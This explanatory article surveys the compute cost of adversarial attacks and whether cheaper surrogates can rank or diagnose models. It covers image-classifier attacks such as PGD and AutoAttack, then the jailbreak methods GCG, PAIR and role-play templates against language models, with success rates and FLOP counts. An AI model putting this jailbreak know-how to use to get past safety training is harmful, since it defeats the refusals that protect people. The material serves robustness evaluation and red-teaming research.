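# The cost of adversarial examples, and whether cheaper surrogates are enough to diagnose a model

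## What adversarial examples are, why they cost compute, and what a diagnosis asks

An adversarial example is an input that someone found by searching for ways to make a machine-learning model fail. Much of the early research concerned image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. In language models, the failure may be a wrong answer or compliance with a request the model ought to refuse. One reason to study such inputs is security, since spammers and malware authors have a motive to search for them too. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason, which applies even when nobody means harm. Suppose a system fails on one random input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. A deliberate search might find a failure that distinguishes this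 system from one that never fails.

A strong search for adversarial examples can run the model thousands of times for a single input, and each run takes more compute as models grow. Testers therefore use surrogates that need less compute, such as attacking a smaller model, disturbing the original model's internal activations, or running a short test to predict the result of a long one. Whether a surrogate is good enough depends on what the tester wants to learn from it.

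### The search

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the search down as an optimisation problem. Take an input x, its correct answer y, and a model with parameters θ (also called weights, the numbers that training adjusts). A loss function L measures how wrong the model's output is. Then fix a set S of allowed changes. The attacker looks for the change δ in S that makes the loss as large as possible:

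max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Without S, the attacker could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog and count the answer "dog" as a failure. For images, S usually contains every change that moves no pixel by more than a small amount ε, on the assumption that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows. Carlini and colleagues concede that this limit matches real threats poorly, but testers who use the same S are measuring the same thing. In malware detection, the size of the change hardly matters, and S contains any program that still does its damage.

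The best-known image example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They changed every pixel in a photograph of a panda by the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, a network for classifying photographs, changed its answer and, as OpenAI describes it, recognised a gibbon with high confidence.

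Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes are enough, using a single unit that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, and the attacker moves each input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε × m × n. The change per pixel is tiny, but a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the effects add up. Random noise of the same size doesn't do this, because its effects cancel on average. The attacker has to work out which way to move each value, and that takes compute.

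Text is harder to search, because an attacker can't change a word by 0.7%. Here S might contain all the short strings that an attacker may insert into a passage. The same change can also work on many inputs. *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers* (2025) defines an adversarial example as a change that maximises the loss on a set of data, which may hold one case or several. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) tested BiDAF, a model that answers questions about a passage, by searching for strings that make it give an answer chosen in advance, whatever the passage is about. The strings worked on nearly half of the questions that ask who, when or where.

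A search may also return an input that does not fool the model. It is convenient to call this an adversarial example too, because otherwise every attack would succeed 100% of the time by definition.

### Counting the cost

In a forward pass, a model computes an output from an input, layer by layer. A backward pass goes through the same layers in reverse and computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each number along the way changed slightly. Training uses the gradient for the weights. An attack uses the gradient for the input, which shows whether to raise or lower each pixel. One backward pass gives the directions for all the pixels at once. A tester who could only run the model forward, and who tested one pixel at a time, would need about 150,000 extra runs for the picture described above.

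A gradient's direction is reliable only near the input where it was computed, so strong attacks take many small steps and compute a new gradient at each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this for images, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses gradients to choose replacements in a string of text.

The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation. For language models the usual estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, gives the reason behind it. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token (a word or piece of a word), which makes two operations. Going backward costs about double, because the computation needs gradients both for the weights and for each layer's inputs. So:

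forward pass ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

backward pass ≈ 4 × parameters × tokens

For a model with 7 billion parameters processing 100 tokens, the forward pass therefore takes about 1.4 TFLOPs (1.4 × 10^12 operations) and the backward pass about 2.8. This estimate omits the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text but matters little for prompts of this size.

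These are rules of thumb, and two exceptions affect how much compute attacks take. The first is that an attack doesn't need the gradient of the weights, so *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) counts the backward pass of an attack step as roughly equal to a forward pass. Ten PGD steps then take about as much compute as 20 forward passes, not 30. The second is convolutional networks, the classic design for images, which apply the same weights at many positions in a picture. The research group Epoch AI found that they use far more operations than their parameter count suggests. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) lists a network with 36 million parameters that needs 10.5 billion FLOPs per picture, about 146 times the estimate from doubling its parameter count. For these models, one has to count the operations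 directly.

The whole bill is then a product:

total cost = restarts × steps × cost per step × inputs

A restart runs the search again from another random starting point, in case the previous search got stuck. Carlini and colleagues report that gradient attacks on standard image tasks generally settle within 100 or 1,000 steps, and that ten or more random starts are effective. The largest network in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* uses 77.6 billion FLOPs per forward pass. Attacking it on 10,000 pictures, with 1,000 steps and ten restarts for each, takes about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOPs, which is 20,000 times as much as classifying those pictures. This is an upper limit, since a tester can stop working on an input once the model fails on it. Stopping early saves the least compute on the most robust models, because most searches on them run to the end.

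Researchers disagree about whether to compare attacks by FLOPs or by running time. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, recommend running time, because an attacker cares about succeeding within a period such as an hour or a day, and some attacks fit more steps into that period. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, prefer FLOPs because running time also depends on hardware and software. FLOPs seem better for studying how an attack's compute grows with model size, though they give little indication of how long the attack takes.

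### Access to the model

How much compute a step takes also depends on what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, while black-box access reveals only the outputs. Suya and colleagues distinguish interfaces that return a score for every category, scores for the top few, or just the winning label. They also separate attackers who can query the target model and adjust from those who can't and must prepare the input on another model, hoping that it transfers.

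An attacker with less information about a model needs more queries. Carlini and colleagues call black-box attacks with over 100,000 queries "not abnormal", and that is orders of magnitude more than the number of steps in a gradient attack. They also point out that a model that withstands every white-box attack will withstand black-box attacks too, but one that withstands every black-box attack may still fail against a white-box attack. A developer testing its own model already has white-box access, so it would use a surrogate to save compute, whereas an outsider may have no other option.

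### What a success rate measures

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases on which an attack makes the model fail. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that this rate depends heavily on how many tries count as one case. They examined a published comparison in which one method got a single try per request and the other was scored on the best of 392. If a request has a 1% chance of working on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. They also ran an experiment with no attack, in which they took 160 requests from an earlier study and sampled 50 answers to each from a small Llama 2 model at a highly random setting. Their automatic judge counted at least one answer as a success for 83% of the requests.

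A fixed number of attempts can also hide differences between models. Ehghaghi and colleagues imagine one model that complies on the first attempt and another that gives in on the tenth. If ten attempts are allowed, the attack success rate is 100% for both.

The measured failure rate also depends on the judge, which for language models is often another language model. If the true rate is α, the measured rate will on average be the judge's hit rate × α plus its false-alarm rate × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both truly fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two models, so a ranking based on these rates would reflect only the judge's errors.

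### Why an attack gives only a lower bound

If every recorded success is real, an attack that breaks the model on 30 of 100 inputs proves that at least 30 of them have a failing version within S. The other 70 may also have failing versions that the search did not reach.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) formalise this in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They define the true adversarial risk as the average, over inputs, of the largest loss that any allowed change can cause. An attack finds one allowed change for each input, and the loss at that change cannot exceed the largest, so the measured risk is a lower bound on the true risk. They call the difference between the two the model's "obscurity" to that attack. This difference can be large, as with one defence for image classifiers that kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation but 0% when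 they attacked it with a stronger method.

The argument holds only if the change lies in S and the judge raises no false alarms. An attack that tampers with activations or weights does not give this kind of lower bound, because users cannot make those changes by typing.

Researchers need evidence to judge how far a given attack underestimates a model's true vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate still rises, and trying attacks of different types. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The final losses lay close together, with no outliers, which is good evidence that more of the same search would add little. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, however, that isolated worse points could still exist. Only a mathematical proof can set an upper bound on the risk. Carlini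 and colleagues judged in 2019 that such proofs were often computationally infeasible even for networks of modest size. A proof also covers only the inputs it was made for.

### Four things a tester may want

The simplest diagnostic task is to rank models by vulnerability. A surrogate can do this even if its numbers are far too low, as long as they put the models in the right order. The natural check is a rank correlation such as Spearman's, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on order. Ehghaghi and colleagues found Spearman correlations of at least 0.91 between their results on two collections of harmful requests. That is high, but if you took a ranking of ten models and swapped first with second, third with fourth, and so on, the correlation with the original would still be 0.94. A high correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that the model ranked first is the most vulnerable.

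Estimating a model's worst-case failure rate requires more than a correct ranking, because the rate itself matters. Linear correlation measures how closely two sets of results follow a straight line. Suppose a low-compute test gives four models failure rates of 1, 2, 3 and 4%, and a strong attack gives 10, 11, 12 and 90%. The rank correlation is a perfect 1 and the linear correlation is about 0.79, but the low-compute test gives no sign that the fourth model fails far more often than the others. Even a perfect linear correlation does not make the low-compute test's rates correct. If the strong attack had given 20, 40, 60 and 80%, the points would lie exactly on a line, but the low-compute rates would still be too low by a factor of twenty. Someone has to run the strong attack on a few models to find the line, and then assume that it holds for the next model.

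A tester may instead want concrete inputs that make the target model fail, which a correlation cannot supply. One verified input is enough to prove that a fault exists, no matter how odd the method that found it or how little compute it used. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of adversarial testing as an "existence proof" and distinguish it from measurement. Collecting striking failures does not show how common they are.

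The hardest goal of a diagnosis is to identify the cause of a failure in a way that helps someone repair the model. A failing input alone rarely identifies the cause. If an inserted string makes a reading-comprehension model fail, the model may be relying on a few words near the answer or on something about the string itself, and the two faults need different remedies. A proposed cause is credible when it predicts new failures. A repair should withstand a new search for failures in the repaired model, since a model can learn to handle the old failing inputs and still have the fault that produced them.

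## Image classifiers: from one gradient step to a suite of attacks

A tester can attack an image classifier twice on the same pictures, once with a method that needs little compute and once with a method that needs much more, and count the failures that the first method misses. Most such comparisons use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, with 10,000 set aside for testing. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly under attack, so a stronger attack gives a lower number.

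### One step or a hundred

The cheapest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full allowance ε, in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(θ, x, y))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. If the loss rose in a straight line, no allowed change could do better. In a real network it curves, so PGD repeats the move in smaller steps of size η:

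x(k+1) = P[ x(k) + η · sign(∇L(θ, x(k), y)) ]

P is the projection, which moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to the nearest edge. If a pixel starts at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, it may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If a step of 2 takes it from 107 to 109, P sets it back to 108. The search starts from the original picture or from a random point within the limit.

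Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, and the passes add up as follows.

| Attack | Forward passes per picture | Backward passes per picture | All passes for 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | 1 | 20,000 |
| 10 steps | 10 | 10 | 200,000 |
| 100 steps | 100 | 100 | 2 million |
| 100 steps, 5 random starts | 500 | 500 | 10 million |

Checking whether the final picture fools the model takes one more forward pass per start. The network described earlier uses 10.5 billion FLOPs per picture, so classifying the test set takes about 10^14 FLOPs. The attack in the last row takes about 10^17, if a backward pass takes as many FLOPs as a forward one.

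In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that with a fixed step size, the loss stops rising after a few steps, so the number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's strength. The best step size also varied from network to network.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model.

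The first is Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. It checks its progress after 22 of its 100 steps, then after 41, 57 and at shrinking intervals from there. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved, it halves the step size and returns to the image with the highest loss so far.

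This first attack maximises the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct category. As p approaches 1, the gradient of this loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction in which to change the pixels. A developer can accidentally cause this by multiplying all of a network's category scores by a large number, which doesn't change its answers. One CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 81.3% on unaltered images. The first attack reduced this only to 79.7%, but the second reduced it to 41.2%.

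The second attack is also Auto-PGD, but with a loss that ignores such scaling. Let z_y be the score of the correct category and z_t that of a chosen wrong one, and let z₁, z₃ and z₄ be the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. The loss is:

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

If someone multiplies every score by 1,000, the factor cancels. The attack takes 100 steps towards each of the nine most likely wrong categories, which are all the wrong categories in CIFAR-10.

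The third, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and succeeds if that change is within ε. It also tries nine categories with 100 steps each. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It alters random square patches of the picture, keeps the alterations that help, and stops after 5,000 forward passes. It is included for models with gradient masking, whose gradients are misleading even though adversarial inputs exist. One such defence is k-winners-take-all, which makes a network's output jump when the picture changes smoothly. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. FAB broke no further pictures, but the targeted Auto-PGD lowered the accuracy to 32.3% and Square Attack lowered it to 20.4%.

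A picture counts as a failure if any of the four attacks makes the network misclassify it. Combining attacks helps even when they are about equally strong, because they can succeed on different pictures. On one network, targeted Auto-PGD alone left 33.6% robust accuracy and FAB alone left 31.2%, but the full suite left 29.4%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. The exception was a network whose developers had run PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or up to 36,000 gradient steps per picture. AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their result with at most 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 Square queries per picture.

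Defences that add randomness take more computation to test. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step for these defences, so 100 steps took 2,000 gradient computations.

### Which part takes the time

AutoAttack runs its attacks in a fixed order and removes an image as soon as one succeeds, so the slow attacks at the end run only on the images that remain. *Less Is More* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) timed each attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the results for a robust network of a standard design, and the share of images successfully attacked for a second network that uses k-winners-take-all.

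| Attack, in order | Passes added per picture (robust network) | Share of running time (robust network) | Pictures broken so far (robust network) | Pictures broken so far (k-winners-take-all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 196 | 3% | 28.6% | 64.3% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 1,244 | 20% | 32.2% | 75.6% |
| FAB | 1,850 | 29% | 32.2% | 75.6% |
| Square Attack | 3,393 | 49% | 32.2% | 86.5% |

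Square Attack takes about half the time. Its number of passes follows almost directly from the robust accuracy, since 67.8% of the pictures reached this last stage and 67.8% of 5,000 queries is 3,390. The early attacks fooled the k-winners-take-all network on far more pictures, so the whole suite needed only 1,818 passes per picture, against 6,683 for the robust network.

Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, name the targeted Auto-PGD as the bottleneck instead. They count backward passes, and Square Attack has none.

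Melis and colleagues found that the last two attacks raised the share of pictures successfully attacked by at most 0.2 percentage points on the three robust networks they tested. They recommend running only the first two attacks, which took 23% of the full suite's time on the network in the table, and keeping the full suite for models with suspect gradients. But a tester has to know which models those are. On the k-winners-take-all network, the shortened suite would have missed failures on 11% of all pictures.

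A small sample could settle this with little computation. Square Attack broke about 45% of the images that had survived the other three attacks on that network. If a tester had run it on 20 of those survivors, chosen at random, the chance of it breaking none of them would have been less than one in 100,000. Detecting milder gradient masking would take a larger sample.

### Attempts to get the same answer for less

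Between 2022 and 2023, three groups tried to match AutoAttack with less compute. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, made two changes to PGD, the first to its starting points. Before each run, their attack nudges the picture to raise some category scores and lower others. They noticed that the nudges that led a given network to misclassify pictures followed a pattern, so Adaptive Auto Attack begins with random nudges, records which ones worked, and draws later ones to match. One network's robust accuracy was 40.0% with matched nudges, 42.5% with random ones, and 55.5% when they deliberately reversed the pattern.

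The second change is to stop attacking pictures that resist. At each restart, the attack ranks the remaining pictures by loss and drops those with the lowest. It drops none at first, then raises the share by ten percentage points each time until it reaches 90%. The pictures it keeps get more steps. This matters little to a tester who wants an overall failure rate, but someone who needs to know about a particular picture may find that the attack dropped it early.

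Liu, Cheng and colleagues tested 35 defences on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. Adaptive Auto Attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 47, by 0.1 points on average, with 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes. For the most robust network, the total number of passes fell from 64.1 million to 6.7 million, and the measured accuracy fell from 65.88% to 65.78%.

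More than half of this saving comes from leaving out Square Attack rather than from the two changes, because Adaptive Auto Attack has no gradient-free part. AutoAttack left 6,588 pictures unbroken on that network and ran 5,000 Square Attack queries on each, for a total of 32.9 million passes. Leaving it out did no harm on these 47 defences, but they did not include k-winners-take-all. The saving was also smaller on three networks whose robustness plain PGD overstated by 18 to 30 points. Forward passes fell by a factor of about 2.7 on those networks, and backward passes by a factor of only 1.5.

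Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues started from DeepFool, an older attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. Take a model with two categories whose output f(x) is positive for one and negative for the other. DeepFool treats the model as a straight line around the current picture and steps to the point where that line would reach zero:

x(k+1) = x(k) − f(x(k)) · ∇f(x(k)) / ‖∇f(x(k))‖²

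If f is 2 and the gradient has length 4, the step has length 0.5. DeepFool usually crosses the boundary between the categories within four steps, but it often overshoots or arrives at a slant, whereas the shortest route meets the boundary at a right angle. SuperDeepFool therefore runs DeepFool until the model's answer flips, keeps only the part of the total change that lies along the gradient at that point, and repeats if the shortened change no longer fools the model. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, SuperDeepFool's median change had length 0.09 and took 25 gradient computations, compared with 0.26 and 14 for DeepFool.

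They then put SuperDeepFool into AutoAttack in two ways, one of which was to replace the targeted Auto-PGD. They tested this version on six adversarially trained networks, limiting the overall length of the change instead of the change to each pixel. Gradient computations fell by a factor of 1.3 to 2.9. Measured robust accuracy stayed within 0.2 points on two networks and dropped by 1.2 to 4.2 points on three, so the new suite was the stronger attack on those three. On the sixth, measured robust accuracy rose from 67.6% to 68.4%, so the new suite missed failures that the old one had found.

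The other version keeps all four attacks and runs SuperDeepFool first. It was up to twice as fast as AutoAttack despite having five attacks, because the slower ones run only on images where SuperDeepFool failed.

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, used a program called AutoAE to choose the attacks. It builds a list from a pool of 11 attacks, repeatedly adding the attack and number of steps that break the most new images per step. They proved that the finished list breaks at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many images as the best possible combination from the same pool with the same total number of steps. The guarantee covers only the network and images used to build the list, so experiments are needed to show how well the list works on other networks.

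AutoAE capped the total at 1,000 steps and built one list of attacks for each type of perturbation limit, using older networks that ranked 49th and 14th on their leaderboards. The lists were then applied unchanged to 45 leading defences. AutoAE's estimates of robust accuracy were at least as low as those of AutoAttack and an earlier automatic method in all but one case, where its estimate was 0.02 points higher than the earlier method's. Most of the gains over AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 were a few hundredths of a point, but one network's accuracy fell from 67.68% to 64.40%, so even AutoAttack can overstate robustness by more than three points. Building the lists took about half the GPU hours of the earlier method and only has to be done once. Neither AutoAE's pool nor Adaptive Auto Attack included any gradient-free attacks.

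### Less waste or a weaker attack

Some of these time savings carry no risk. A tester can stop attacking a picture once the model misclassifies it, or run a quick attack before the slow ones, and still count every picture that the original suite would have broken. Dropping resistant pictures is risky, though evidence from 47 defences suggests the risk is worth taking. Removing Square Attack saves the most time but is safe only if the model's gradients are sound. Neither the time saved nor close agreement with the original suite on a set of similar, adversarially trained networks is enough to tell which kind of change someone has made.

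A weaker attack can even rank defences wrongly. Liu, Cheng and colleagues also ran plain PGD on their 35 CIFAR-10 defences, with four starts of 25 steps each. The top two networks had almost the same robust accuracy, 66.75% and 66.72%. Under AutoAttack, the first kept 65.88%, but the second dropped to 36.45% and ranked 33rd.

AutoAttack is still the standard in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, and *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it the most reliable evaluation so far. Many researchers also report PGD. For example, *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares fast adversarial training methods, uses both AutoAttack and PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps. The two attacks can still produce very different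 scores. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), the same network scores 51.31% under PGD with 50 steps and 42.43% under AutoAttack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that such scores remain sensitive to an attack's settings and implementation.

Researchers short of compute now tend to run a reduced version of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the test images and 40 steps instead of 100, which is about a tenth of the gradient steps, and its scores are roughly 0.5% above those on RobustBench. That is accurate enough to separate networks several points apart, but many neighbours on the leaderboard are closer together. Testing fewer images adds sampling error but doesn't weaken the attack on each image. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images,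 which gives a robust accuracy near 50% a standard error of about 1.6 points.

Besides saving compute, another reason to choose a gentler test is that a strong attack can leave too little accuracy to rank models by. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares ordinary image classifiers, and AutoAttack pushes nearly all of them below 10% accuracy, so the study uses the fast gradient sign method and PGD instead. For two of its training setups, robustness improved under this test but not under AutoAttack, although the differences were not statistically significant. Another option is to keep the strong attack and shrink ε. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared networks with and without pooling layers, which condense neighbouring values into one. At the usual limit of 8/255, both kinds had zero robust accuracy under PGD. At 2/255, one network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.1% without pooling layers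 and 17.2% with them.

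## Language models: the cost of a search step and the effect of model size

A language model reads its input as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker has to swap whole tokens. A token can't be changed slightly in the direction of the gradient the way a pixel can.

An attacker has far too many possible strings to try them all. Ehghaghi and colleagues put typical vocabularies at 30,000 to 150,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, adding 20 tokens to a request allows 10^100 possible strings. Changing only one of those tokens still allows 2 million options, each of which takes a forward pass to test.

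### One step of GCG

Greedy Coordinate Gradient cuts the 2 million options down to a number that a tester can afford. Ehghaghi and colleagues used it to look for jailbreaks, prompts that make a model comply with a request it ought to refuse. Their version starts by adding 20 exclamation marks to a harmful request. The loss measures how unlikely the model is to begin its answer with "Sure, here is", since a model that begins this way often goes on to comply. Each step then runs as follows:

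1. A backward pass computes the gradient for every position in the added text. For each token in the vocabulary, this gives an estimate of how far the loss would fall if that token stood in that position. The attack keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each of the 20 positions, which makes 5,120 possible swaps.
2. The attack draws 128 of these swaps at random and runs the model forward on each of the 128 resulting strings.
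3. It keeps the string with the lowest loss.

The forward passes are necessary because a different token may lie too far from the current one for the gradient to be reliable. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) explains that the search uses the gradient only to pick candidates, then chooses between them using the model's actual loss. Progress is slow because each step changes one token. In one run on a version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, ten steps replaced some of the exclamation marks with fragments such as ".py" and "Ironically", and the model then answered a request about stealing cars.

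### The compute for one step

Ehghaghi and colleagues estimate the compute for a step from the number of passes:

FLOPs per step ≈ (128 + 3) × 2 × N × L + 2 × N × R + 2 × J × K

N is the number of parameters in the target model. L is the length of the request plus the added text, and R is the length of the reply, both in tokens. J is the number of parameters in the judge, and K is the number of tokens it reads. The 128 is the number of candidate strings. The 3 is for the gradient, made up of the usual 2 for a backward pass and 1 for scoring the whole vocabulary.

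With 7 billion parameters and 100 tokens, as in the earlier example, 131 forward passes at 1.4 TFLOPs each take 183 TFLOPs. A reply of 250 tokens takes 3.5 TFLOPs. The search takes about 52 times as much compute as the reply, and this ratio is the same for a model of any size because both amounts are proportional to the parameter count N.

Nearly all of the search's compute goes into testing candidates. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* replaces GCG's backward pass with a predicted gradient but tests the candidates as before, so by this formula it can save at most 3/131 of the compute, or about 2%. Testing fewer candidates would save much more, but each step would have fewer swaps to choose from.

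The judge's share of the compute is hard to determine because the formula and input lengths given by Ehghaghi and colleagues do not reproduce their totals. Their judge has 8 billion parameters and a stated average input of about 2,000 tokens, so one verdict would take 32 TFLOPs, yet some of the totals they report for whole attacks are below 10 TFLOPs. According to their appendix, they cut the request and reply to at most 2,500 characters before passing them to the judge, which is perhaps 600 tokens plus the judge's instructions. They don't explain the mismatch. Comparisons between models are still useful because every model had the same judge.

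*Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) tracked the compute of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Each step tested 512 candidates, which *Claudini* (2026) also lists as GCG's default. A step took 330 TFLOPs on average and a reply of 256 tokens took 3.8 TFLOPs, so one step took as much compute as 87 replies. (Another table in the paper gives a ratio of 92.) The step took less than twice the 183 TFLOPs calculated above, despite having four times as many candidates. One reason is that the candidates all begin with the same request, so a computer can process that part once and cache the result.

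Over 250 steps, this attack takes about 8 × 10^16 FLOPs for a single request, the compute needed to generate nearly 22,000 replies. The standard set of HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 200 requests. Attacking all of them would take about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOPs, roughly the upper limit calculated earlier for attacking the largest image network on 10,000 pictures.

*Sockpuppetting* (2026) reports that running GCG separately on each of 100 requests took the equivalent of 18 to 24 hours per model on an A100, a data-centre GPU. That is 11 to 14 minutes per request.

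GCG looks less demanding when measured in GPU hours than in FLOPs, because a GPU can process many candidates in parallel but has to generate a reply one token at a time. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed 3 to 10 GPU hours to run ten GCG steps on 200 requests, compared with half an hour to an hour for ready-made templates, which involve no search.

### More steps or more replies

GCG normally uses almost all of this compute to find one string, then samples a single reply, which takes less than 0.01% of the total. Beyer and colleagues tried taking fewer steps and sampling more replies. In the best cases, this did as much harm as the original attack with about a hundredth of the compute. Sampling between 100 and 200 replies was the most efficient way to match the original attack.

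They also sampled 1,000 replies to each of 100 HarmBench requests with no attack. That takes about as much compute as 12 GCG steps on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply.

| Target model | No attack, 1,000 replies | GCG, 1 reply | GCG, 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 32% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 45% | 25% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 9% | 3% | 12% |
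| Llama 2 7B, "deeply aligned" | 9% | 6% | 37% |

The last two models have extra defences. Circuit breakers act on a model's internal activations, and the developers of the "deeply aligned" model trained it to resume refusing even after it has started to comply.

On Llama 3.1 8B, asking the plain question 1,000 times found almost as many failures as a full search with 50 replies, using about a twentieth of the compute. On the deeply aligned model, it found only a quarter as many as the search. Repeated sampling can therefore replace the search on a model with weak defences, but it would have badly underestimated the deeply aligned model's failure rate.

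The judge's false alarms probably inflate the first column most, because with 1,000 replies the judge has many chances to be wrong. When two people checked a sample of the replies that the judge had counted as harmful, they agreed with the judge in only 54% to 59% of cases.

The number of replies also affects the ranking. Gemma 3 1B looks safer than Llama 3.1 8B with one reply after GCG, but less safe with 50. The order stays reversed after Beyer and colleagues correct for false alarms.

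### Compute to 50% risk

The compute needed to break a model depends on both the number of steps and the compute per step. Ehghaghi and colleagues combine the two in a risk-compute curve. For each number of steps allowed, they calculate the risk, which is the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded so far, and the average compute used per request. The attack on each request ends once it succeeds.

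"Compute to 50% risk" is the average compute used per request by the time the attack has succeeded on at least half of the requests. Suppose each step takes 10 TFLOPs, and an attack on four requests succeeds on the first after one step, on the second after two, on the third after five, and never on the fourth. The risk reaches 50% after two steps, when the attack has used 10 TFLOPs on the first request and 20 on each of the others, so compute to 50% risk is 17.5 TFLOPs. It would still be 17.5 if the attack had never succeeded on the third request, because the measure doesn't reflect how much longer the harder half of the requests would take. It is infinite if the attack never reaches 50%.

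Ehghaghi and colleagues used this measure to compare GCG with two other attacks. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request after each refusal. The third attack puts the request into ready-made templates, which might ask the model to play an unscrupulous character or translate the request into a simple code. The base version of Tulu 3 has not yet been trained to refuse requests, and all three attacks succeeded against it on every HarmBench request within ten steps. Their success rates were therefore identical, but compute to 50% risk was 59.3 TFLOPs for GCG, 11.2 for PAIR and 9.2 for the templates.

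Success here means that the judge labeled a reply unsafe. One success shown in the paper began as a request for help with pirating files. By the tenth step, PAIR had rewritten it as a harmless request for a guide to sharing open-source software, but the judge still labeled the answer unsafe.

Tulu 3 also shows how well a low-compute attack can rank models. Its developers released a version from each stage of training, and the three attacks ranked the four versions in the same order.

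| Version of Tulu 3 | GCG success in ten steps | Template success in ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 50% |
| Preference training | 52% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning | 54% | 90% |
| Base | 100% | 100% |

The templates alone would have been enough to identify the most robust version. However, their results differed by 23 percentage points between two versions on which GCG's results were nearly the same. The two methods also disagreed on another model, Qwen3. A safety-trained version of it resisted templates slightly better than the original but was easier to break with GCG.

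### Larger models

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, on HarmBench.

| Parameters | GCG: TFLOPs to 50% risk | GCG: success in ten steps | Templates: TFLOPs to 50% risk | Templates: success in ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

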